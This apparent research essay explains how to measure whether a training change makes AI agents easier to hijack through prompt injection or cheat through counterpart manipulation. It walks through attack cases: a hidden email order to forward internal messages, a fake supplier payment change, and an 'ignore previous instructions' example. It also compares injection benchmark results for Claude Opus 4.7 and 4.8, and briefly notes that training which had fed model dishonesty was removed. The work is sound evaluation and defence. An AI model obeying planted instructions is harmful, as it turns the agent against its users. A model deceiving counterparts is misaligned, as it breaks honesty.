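# Measuring whether a training change makes AI agents easier to hijack or cheat

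## The two ways an agent is turned against its user, and the training changes in question

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. It reads its task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, in a loop. Strangers write much of what an agent reads, and some of them try to turn it against its user. They can plant instructions in text the agent will read, an attack called prompt injection, or they can do business with the agent openly and cheat it.

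Protections around the model, such as detectors for planted instructions, stop some of these attacks. Whether the rest succeed depends on how the developer trained the model. Developers retrain often, for reasons that may be unrelated to either kind of attack, so a new version can be more honest or more skilled than the last one and also easier to hijack or cheat.

### Whose instructions count

Identifying either failure requires some view of whom the agent works for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Tool outputs and text that a user quotes or attaches have no authority by default. The model should therefore treat an instruction on a web page as information about the page, rather than as a command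 to follow.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. The model's principals are the parties whose instructions it gives weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic, the operators (companies that build products on Claude, roughly OpenAI's "developers") and the users. Everyone and everything else is a non-principal, including search results, forwarded documents, the other side in a negotiation and other companies' agents.

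A non-principal is not necessarily hostile. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and it allows Claude to be suspicious of another agent once that agent shows ill intent. A counterpart is a party that the agent deals with but does not work for, such as a supplier, a customer or a rival agent.

### An order hidden in an email

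Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the text of a dozen messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to collect the past week's internal messages and forward them to an outside address. The manager wouldn't see this instruction, but the agent reads it with the rest of the text. If the agent then searches the mailbox and forwards what it finds, the attack has worked.

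Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety and capability tests, gives much the same example. It defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results that an agent processes during a task. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for such attacks, describes a sequence in which a user gives an instruction, the agent calls a tool to carry it out, and the tool's response contains a second instruction from an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent uses another tool to carry out the second instruction and this harms the user. An attack meant to steal data counts as a success only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it on.

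This is indirect injection, which is what "prompt injection" usually means without an adjective. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. OpenAI's specification includes the example of a customer who tells a developer's car-selling bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents because the victim does nothing wrong and the attacker needs no access to the system. Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

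*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model might obey a stranger's email. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so any separation between them has to come from training. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders can coax into using its privileges for them, and says the flaw may never be completely fixed.

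Developers label the parts of a model's input as system, user, tool output and so on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely less on these labels than on the style of the text. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so only the label could make a difference. When the researchers put text written in a user's style under a tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

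The agent that forwards the mail was wrong about who was giving orders, though it may not have believed anything false about the world.

### A worthless membership

Now suppose the agent buys stock for a small shop and asks a wholesaler for a price on soft drinks. The wholesaler replies that its best prices are for members, and that membership costs a few thousand dollars. The agent pays but never gets the better prices. Something close to this happened in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

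The wholesaler wrote openly as a wholesaler, with nothing hidden in the message. The agent recognised it as one, and buying from wholesalers was the agent's job. A model that always identified the speaker correctly could lose the same money. The agent misjudged whether to believe the offer, where "believe" means only that it acted as if the offer were true.

This is an example of manipulation by a counterpart, which means getting an agent to act against its principal's interest through lies, pressure or bad offers, without hidden instructions. Some researchers define manipulation more narrowly. The scoring guide in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses "manipulation" only for pressure and misleading framing, and "deception" for demonstrably false claims. The distinction matters little to the shop owner, who loses the money in both cases.

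Security tools are poorly suited to catching genuine counterparties that cheat. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, describe a seller that has the right web domain and payment address and delivers its service, but charges 30% above its own listed price. Checks on identity and injected instructions correctly find nothing, because the seller has neither impersonated anyone nor injected anything. Six of the twenty kinds of fraud in the benchmark involve a genuine counterparty like this. The paper's own detectors flagged overcharging in 3% of the sessions that contained it, a lower rate than the 6.5% they flagged among honest sessions. Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices also vary. In the simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, and catching more of the cheating would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate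 trade.

The two failures also need different remedies. Against injection, a developer can aim for something like a flat rule that the agent ignores commands in tool outputs, and an agent that summarises email loses little by following it. A purchasing agent can't apply such a rule to suppliers, because if it disbelieved all of them it could buy nothing. It has to weigh their statements as evidence. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between models, grades a buyer's credulity from 0, for a buyer who ignores or questions everything, to 4, for one so trusting that it goes against its own interest. A useful purchasing agent presumably falls between these extremes, and a training change can push it in either direction.

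### When a supplier's policy changes

The line between hijacking an agent and cheating it is not always clear. Suppose an agent has used the same supplier for months. An email then arrives in the supplier's name, saying that invoices are now due in advance to a new account and asking the agent to update its records. The agent updates the records and pays, and no goods arrive.

Both descriptions fit. "Please update your records" is an instruction from a party with no authority to give one, so an agent that complies because it was instructed to has fallen for an injection. But the email also contains a claim of a kind that honest suppliers often make, and an agent that pays because it believes the claim has been too trusting. Attackers deliberately exploit this overlap. One strategy in *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, is to add institutional rules and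 reference numbers to the fraudulent request until it looks like a step in a formal process.

The overlap seems to be growing. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into cooperating. One reported attack on ChatGPT was written as a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials and claimed that the assistant had full authorization to process employee profiles. It worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that filters do badly against such messages because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

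One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the model followed a malicious instruction. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed with a reader that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection because the model had never obeyed the hostile website. The test is right in principle but hard to apply to the supplier's email, because the payment looks the same whether or not the agent was following such an instruction.

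An easier rule is to ask whether the act was part of the agent's job. Paying this supplier was, so the misdirected payment counts as manipulation by a counterpart. If the same email had got the agent to send out the shop's customer list, which no purchase requires, it would count as injection. This rule has exceptions too. In another of the specification's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company wiki, and an intruder has tampered with the page. The user has given the page some authority, and changing security settings is the task, but some of the instructions are the intruder's. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user before it disables anything. That is also good advice for the supplier's email, whichever kind of failure it would be. But anyone counting failures has to classify them, and two test suites that classify them differently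 will not give comparable numbers.

### What developers change in training

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of writing to predict text, then turns it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, such as good answers or completed tasks, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. For agents, the tasks are set in environments, which are simulated settings with tools, a goal and a scoring rule. One environment might be a mock shop where the model haggles with suppliers and is scored on its final bank balance. If the score depends only on the balance and lying to suppliers raises it, the model learns to lie as well as to haggle.

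A training change adds, removes or alters data or environments between two versions of a model. At least four kinds of change could plausibly affect how easily outsiders can turn an agent against its user.

**Removing environments.** Removing a training environment removes the good lessons along with the bad, so an agent that no longer meets hostile suppliers in training may trust real ones too readily. This appears to have happened with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic dropped the training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents that had contributed to dishonesty in the previous model. Removal could also help if the environment had rewarded the model for acting on whatever it read.

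**Fine-tuning on task demonstrations.** Examples of agents that stick to the user's task may teach a model to ignore stray commands. Zhan and colleagues found that 6.6% of their basic attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 fine-tuned for tool use, compared with 23.6% against a GPT-4 that had only a prompt explaining the tools. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that fine-tuning helped. Demonstrations might also make a model easier to hijack. If every document in them is benign and worth acting on, nothing in them teaches the model that some documents are not. Ye and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on fixed pairings of role and task taught models to rely on shortcuts instead of identifying who is speaking.

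**Filtering out dangerous material.** How filtering affects an agent's susceptibility to being hijacked or cheated is mostly conjecture, and much depends on what the filter removes. A model that has read little about fraud or hacking may be worse at recognising either when it is the target. A filter that happened to remove records of models obeying planted commands might make the next model less inclined to obey them. A filter aimed at weapons chemistry has no obvious way of causing either failure, so if susceptibility rose after such a change, it would make sense to look for another cause first.

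**Adding training on attacks** is the change most directly meant to help. Early models learned to follow instructions but not to choose among them, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), and developers responded by training models on conflicts between sources with different levels of authority. OpenAI reports that this kind of training made its models more robust to injections in tool outputs. It also runs automated attackers against its agents and retrains the agents on the attacks that succeed, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Ye and colleagues warn that a model may only memorise the attacks it has seen and remain vulnerable to new ones. There is also little reason to expect training against hidden orders to help with a wholesaler's membership offer, which contains no order for the agent to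 refuse.

These are arguments about what might happen, and for most of these changes there are arguments in both directions, so someone has to measure the effect. A shop owner about to move a purchasing agent to a new model version wants to know whether that version is easier to hijack or cheat. If it is, the owner can keep the old version or lower the agent's spending limit without knowing the cause. The developer also needs to know whether the training change caused the problem, because restoring the old training would bring back its faults, and wouldn't help if the cause lay elsewhere.

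## How to measure prompt-injection success so that two versions can be compared

The usual measure of resistance to prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. If a developer measures 5% for the old version of a model and 8% for the new one, the new one may be easier to hijack, but the difference could also come from the test. The rate depends on who attacked, how often, through which tools, and what the tester counted as a success. The two rates are comparable only if these were the same for both versions, and even then some tests favour one version.

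### What the rate depends on

Testers first choose a surface, the kind of tool through which the agent acts and the injection arrives. In tool use, the agent calls functions such as a mail search. In coding, it works in a terminal and a code repository. In computer use, it reads screenshots and moves a mouse, and in browser use, it reads and clicks through web pages. Results don't carry over well from one surface to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Across 13 models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded in tool use and 3.1% in computer use, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

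The tester can run a fixed set of attacks unchanged against every model, or use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises each attack in response to what the target does. A fixed set takes little effort to run and is repeatable. An adaptive attacker is closer to what a deployed agent faces, but the attacks then differ between models, so some of the difference in scores may come from the attacker's luck or persistence.

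The tester also sets the number of attempts, usually written k. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to succeed.

The success rate depends on whether you count attempts or scenarios. A scenario is one combination of a user's task, a place for the injection and a goal for the attacker. In the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, but attackers broke 13 of its 37 scenarios (35%) at least once. The rate also depends on whether you count every attempt or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it, so the competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

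Many models can reason in text before they act, and testers can often switch this off. The setting has to be the same for both versions because reasoning can raise or lower the attack success rate, and it is better to report results with reasoning on and off. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against two variants of Kimi K2, 30% worked on the variant that reasons and 35% on the one that doesn't. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning lowered the success rate in coding and raised it in the browser.

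Whether to test with safeguards on depends on what the result is for. The shop owner uses the whole system and wants the attack success rate with detectors running. A developer who wants to know how a training change affected the model needs the rate with detectors off, because a good detector can hide that the model has become easier to hijack.

Finally, a program can decide whether an attack worked by searching the record of tool calls for the forbidden action, but it needs to check what the agent passed to each tool as well as the tool's name. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark whose program checked only the names. If the attacker wanted a database query and the user's task also needed one, an agent that ignored the injection and did its job counted as hijacked. On one set of recorded runs, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%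 when the program also checked what the agent had passed to the tool.

Some goals leave no clear trace in the tool calls, so testers often use another model to judge success. In the Gray Swan competition, a program checked for the harmful action in most scenarios, while a model scored whether the agent's final message hid the attack from the user. Model judges and simple text checks can disagree widely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. One method, translating the request into a rarely used language, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check for refusal phrases but 2.7% according to a model judge. In many of the supposed successes they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

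A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in about 87% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, even if the model never follows an injected instruction.

Testers also have to decide how far an attack must get to count as a success. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, malicious pop-ups lured the agent 52.4% of the time but achieved the attacker's goal only 17.1% of the time. Either measure is reasonable, as long as testers use the same one for both versions.

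### From one attempt to many

If every attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works on 1% of attempts. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once, even though the attack itself has not improved.

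The formula is correct for a single scenario, but it can be wrong when p is an average over many scenarios, which is what developers usually publish. Suppose two models are tested on the same ten scenarios. Against the first model, attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other nine. Against the second, attacks succeed 10% of the time in every scenario. Both models have an average success rate of 10% per attempt, so the formula gives 99.5% for both after 50 attempts. But an attacker who makes 50 attempts at each scenario will break only 10% of the first model's scenarios, and can expect to break about 99.5% of the second's.

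The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario separately and then average the results. Because the curve flattens as p rises, averaging p first overstates the share of scenarios that independent attempts will break, unless p is the same in every scenario.

Attack success rates vary widely between real scenarios. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 50 attacks on each of 21 scenarios against one small open model. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three where no attack succeeded. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same problem with five injection tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25, whereas the simple formula, which treats every attempt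 as an independent 57% chance, would have predicted almost exactly 100% after 25.

A better prediction has to account for how much the scenarios vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. When k is large, the share of cases still unbroken after k attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than the simple formula's (1 − p)^k. A small α means that many cases are nearly unbreakable. In one of the paper's simulations, α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average success rate of about 9% per attempt. Fifty attempts would break about 66% of such cases, whereas the simple formula predicts 99%. On jailbreak data, the method used 100 attempts per request to predict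 the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive baseline.

The formula is also unreliable for adaptive attackers because they learn from each failure. Their later attempts are not independent of the earlier ones and may be more likely to work. This effect can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate, so the tester has to run the attempts.

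Which version looks safer can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose attacks on the old version always succeed in one of ten scenarios and never in the others, while attacks on the new version succeed 5% of the time in every scenario. On a single attempt, the new version looks twice as safe, with a 5% success rate against the old version's 10%. After 50 attempts per scenario, the attacker has succeeded at least once in 10% of the old version's scenarios and about 92% of the new one's. Feng and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind between two jailbreak methods, where the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

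Reporting both units helps, and reporting results for each scenario helps more. Results for each scenario also matter because, as CAISI points out, some attacks do more harm than others. Its five tasks ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. If a new version resisted more of the harmless emails but fewer of the thefts, its average could improve even though it was worse to deploy.

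### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A low score on a fixed set of attacks may mean only that the set is old. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks were refined in a loop. In one version, a language model proposed an attack, a critic scored the defended system's response, and the program used the most promising attempts to write new ones. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

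One of the twelve was the model from *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which its developers had trained to resist injections. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated workplaces, succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search broke 69%, and human attackers collectively broke all of them. So if an automated search finds no successful attacks, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

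CAISI had found something similar in a widely used model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. It resisted the existing AgentDojo attacks much better than the previous version had. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, developing them on a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace and testing them on the held-out tasks. The strongest old attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments, which they weren't designed for.

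Despite this result, the upgrade may still have helped, since the previous version might have done just as badly, or worse, against attacks written for it. But testing with the old attacks couldn't measure how the upgraded model would fare against someone trying to break it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their adaptive attackers a lot of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. If such attacks succeed against both versions nearly every time, the success rate no longer separates them. One solution is to measure the attacker's effort as well. *SecPO* (2026), which describes a method of training against injections, reports that the average successful attack took 109 queries before the training and 227 after it, and that its cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That difference could matter to a shop that faces opportunistic fraud, though probably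 less to a bank.

### The main instruments

The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is a fixed set of 4,700 attacks from a competition held in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a clerk's assistant had access to the medical records of a hundred patients. Only about 62,000 attempts worked, but participants broke every model in every scenario. The organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter model judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario.

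A tester replays these attacks and reports the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. In 2025, one attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. The version in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is narrower, with 19 scenarios, only indirect injections, and attacks that Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models. Anthropic now considers the benchmark largely saturated. So few attacks succeed against recent models that much of the remaining difference between them is noise.

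Shade, also from Gray Swan, is an adaptive attack program that combines search, reinforcement learning and lessons from human attackers. The standard version found no successful coding attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one on 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. Anthropic measured its success on the same 40 scenarios after one attempt and after 200. Strengthening the attacker keeps the test informative, but scores from different system cards can no longer be compared, so the tester has to run the new attacker against the old version too, as Anthropic did.

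For computer use, Anthropic kept the previous attacker and ran only 14 cases, so each one moves the 200-attempt result by 7.1 percentage points. Anthropic traces one apparent increase to a single case that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. More attempts on the same few scenarios won't solve this, because they reveal little about scenarios the tester didn't include. Shaw calculates that reliably detecting even a drop from 60% to 35% would take 62 attack scenarios per condition.

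In a live bug bounty, people compete for prizes by attacking the models directly. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran one for a week in 2026, with four scenarios each in tool use, coding and browser use. The organisers hid the names of the models, so participants couldn't choose a target by reputation. Each participant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, which limits how much one attacker can raise the count. Anthropic reports successes as a share of all chat attempts.

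A big advantage of a bounty is that skilled people attack both versions in the same week. But they choose where to spend their effort, and a few of them can strongly influence the results. In the earlier Gray Swan competition, five attack templates worked across several models with little change, and for four of these, a single participant had contributed every example. Anthropic's bounty is also a poor way to compare Claude with competing models, because the Claude models ran without safeguards while the others ran in their production configurations, which may have included some. This doesn't affect a comparison between two Claude versions.

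Anthropic's browser test is between a fixed set of attacks and a bounty. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it, adapted their attacks to Claude Opus 4.7 in complex web environments, and every other model received the finished attacks. Anthropic selected 129 environments, kept them out of the training of the models it tested, and ran each one ten times. A program in each environment checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did.

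### Attacks written for the older version

Replaying attacks developed against the old version biases the comparison in favor of the new one. If attackers spend a month on the old version and keep what works, their collection will be fitted to that version's weaknesses. The new version may have different weaknesses, so it will tend to resist more of these attacks even if it is no more robust overall. In replays by Zou and colleagues, attacks succeeded most often on the models they were written for, which fits this pattern.

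Attacks collected against the old version are fitted to it, which biases the comparison in favor of the new version, and luck adds to this bias. Some attacks enter the collection because they happened to work once, and Dziemian and colleagues found that many failed when replayed against the same model they had worked on. Comparing the old version's original successes with the new version's replays would therefore show an improvement even if the two models were identical. Replaying the whole collection against both versions removes the bias from luck, but not the bias from fitting the attacks to the old version.

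Since the bias favours the newer version, a bad result for it is more informative than a good one. A new version that does better on attacks developed against its predecessor may be more robust or just different. If it does worse despite the bias, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

The size of this bias depends on the models. In the Gray Swan competition, the 44 attacks in the replay set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks found on a robust old version will therefore probably carry over fairly well to a weaker successor, but attacks found on a weak old version could make a stronger successor look much more robust than it is.

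The best way to compare two versions is to give attackers the same amount of time with each, then replay every attack against both. A version that does worse on both sets of attacks is very likely easier to hijack. If each version does worse on the attacks developed against it, the two have different weaknesses. This method roughly doubles the work of finding attacks, which may be why testers so often reuse old ones.

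### Injections that never arrive

An agent that never reaches the malicious page can't follow the injection on it. If the tester counts every run, a model that navigates poorly looks safe, and a new version that navigates better looks easier to hijack only because it reads more injections.

Errors in the benchmark can also distort the results. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, a software error kept 39 of the 43 malicious texts from reaching the agent, but all 43 were counted as attacks. That error alone would have made the models look safe, but flawed scoring by tool name inflated the attack success rate, which was reported as 62.8% for one open model. After Shaw repaired both faults, that model reached the malicious text in 41 of 43 attacks and obeyed none of them.

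The problem is subtler when the agent opens the right page but doesn't need to read it. WASP, a browser benchmark, asks an agent to post a comment on a software issue to say that the team is working on it. The injection is in the issue's description, which the agent can ignore. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) changed the task so that the correct comment depended on whether the description mentioned critical data loss, which meant the agent had to read the text containing the attack.

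Anthropic's browser test deals with this by counting only the injections that the model viewed. This is a clear improvement, but two versions may then face somewhat different sets of attacks. If the more capable version also reaches the harder pages, its rate includes attacks that the other version never saw. Comparing the versions only on scenarios that both reached would remove this difference but leave a smaller sample.

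### False alarms and unfinished work

A model that refuses to call any tools will never be hijacked by an injection, but it is also useless as an agent. AgentDojo therefore measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, as well as the attack success rate. Task completion under attack distinguishes an agent that ignores the injection and finishes the task from one that stops working when it sees something suspicious.

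However, a completed task doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack. In *SecPO*, the defended model also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on it. In one of these, a project's documentation described an extra piece of insecure code as required. The agent wrote and ran that code, and also made the repair the user had asked for.

False alarms, in which a model or detector treats harmless content as an attack, need a separate test on harmless tasks. Shaw added a second model to review each tool call made by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The reviewer did not reduce successful attacks, and it raised the rate of false rejections on harmless tasks to 11.5%. A report that gave only the attack success rate would have missed this harm.

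The false-alarm rate also helps show how training changed the model. If the model has become less suspicious of everything it reads, it will raise fewer false alarms and fall for more attacks. If it has become worse at telling attacks from ordinary text, it can raise more false alarms and also fall for more attacks. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often than Opus 4.7, and argues that it strikes a better balance despite being somewhat easier to hijack. Whether a user should agree depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a successful attack. For example, it makes sense for an agent that sorts newsletters to be more trusting than one that pays invoices.

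## Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 compared on prompt injection

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. For Opus 4.8, it removed training that had taught the model to cope with hostile agents, and the new version did worse on several prompt-injection tests. The removal may have caused the worse results, but Anthropic doesn't claim this, and the results are mixed.

### What Anthropic removed

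Opus 4.7 had training in "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains this briefly in the Opus 4.8 system card, alongside results from Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation.

Anthropic says the removal made Opus 4.8 easier to scam and worse at negotiating deals with other agents, so it did less well in the simulated business. Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection in this passage. It reports those results in a separate chapter and gives no cause for the decline.

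One independent reviewer of the system card strongly suspected that the same removal was the cause, because a model without practice against adversarial agents should be easier to exploit. This is plausible because in a business simulation, a rival's messages reach the agent through its tools, for example as emails, so a model that learns to distrust them might also become warier of other text that arrives through tools. But this depends on whether the adversarial agents in the training only lied and haggled or also sent commands for the model to obey. Anthropic hasn't said which they did, how much training it removed, or what else it changed between the two versions.

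Robustness has also fallen between versions at OpenAI, which announced no such removal. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026. OpenAI's robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. This is a larger proportional increase than any between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so a fall in robustness is not by itself a sign that a developer has removed protective training.

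### Results with safeguards off

The table below shows Anthropic's results with safeguards off, as attack success rates in percent. Reasoning was on unless noted. Two other models are included for comparison. Sonnet 4.6 is an older and cheaper Claude model, and Mythos Preview is a more capable one that Anthropic had not released to the general public.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
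|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, success within 100 attempts | 6.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 | – |
| Tool use, success within 100 attempts, reasoning off | 4.8 | 14.4 | 20.7 | – |
| Coding, per attempt | 2.34 | 7.03 | 12.71 | 0.0 |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 60.0 | 57.5 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.46 | 7.14 | 12.0 | 0.43 |
| Computer use, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7.1 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 21.4 |
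| Browser, per attempt | 40.0 | 31.5 | 50.7 | 5.9 |
| Browser, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 78.3 | 62.8 | 76.0 | 14.0 |

The tool-use figures come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which is largely saturated, and suggest a small loss of robustness. The benchmark has 19 scenarios, so one scenario accounts for 5.3 percentage points, more than the 3.6-point gap between 6.0% and 9.6%. With reasoning off, the gap is 9.6 points, or nearly two scenarios.

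The one-week live bug bounty is better evidence that the loss is real, since the same people attacked both versions. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

**Coding.** Each attack attempt succeeded three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. But when attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded at least once in almost the same number of scenarios, 23 of 40 for Opus 4.8 and 24 of 40 for Opus 4.7.

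The published percentages suggest that about 560 of 8,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and about 190 of 8,000 against Opus 4.7. In scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded, the success rate was about 12% against Opus 4.8 and 4% against Opus 4.7. Upgrading to Opus 4.8 would therefore help an attacker who can plant only one or two injections, but not one who can try hundreds of times. With reasoning off, 17.44% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 10.43% against Opus 4.7, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in nearly every scenario for both models.

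This test is reasonably fair to both versions because Gray Swan did not train the attacker against either. It is less fair to Sonnet 4.6, which Gray Swan did use as a training target. Anthropic warned in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that, for this reason, Sonnet 4.6's results are not directly comparable. Some of Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 in coding may come from how Gray Swan trained the attacker.

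Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on computer use. The attacker broke seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7, and its attempts succeeded about 15 times as often against Opus 4.8. With reasoning off, it broke nine scenarios against Opus 4.8, succeeding in 6.21% of attempts, and three against Opus 4.7, succeeding in 0.39%.

The per-attempt comparison is less reliable than it looks. Each model faced 2,800 attempts, so Opus 4.7's rate implies 13 successes, all in one scenario, and Opus 4.8's implies 200 across seven scenarios. Those 200 may be spread fairly evenly, or nearly all of them may come from one scenario, with a single success in each of the other six. Most of the fifteenfold difference could therefore come from one scenario.

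The number of scenarios the attacker broke is a safer measure, and it was slightly higher for Opus 4.8 than for Sonnet 4.6, which had six. With reasoning on, only the per-attempt rate supports Anthropic's description of Opus 4.8 as a middle ground between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in computer use.

Part of the gap may be due to how well Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that it did so better than Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that computer-use attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% after 200. These figures are only roughly comparable with the later ones because the attacker may have been different. They suggest that resistance in computer use improved sharply with Opus 4.7 and that Opus 4.8 lost part of that gain.

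**Browser use.** By contrast, attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5% of attempts) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%). With reasoning off, the rates were 17.8% for Opus 4.8 and 41.1% for Opus 4.7. But the professional red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which biases the test in favour of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model.

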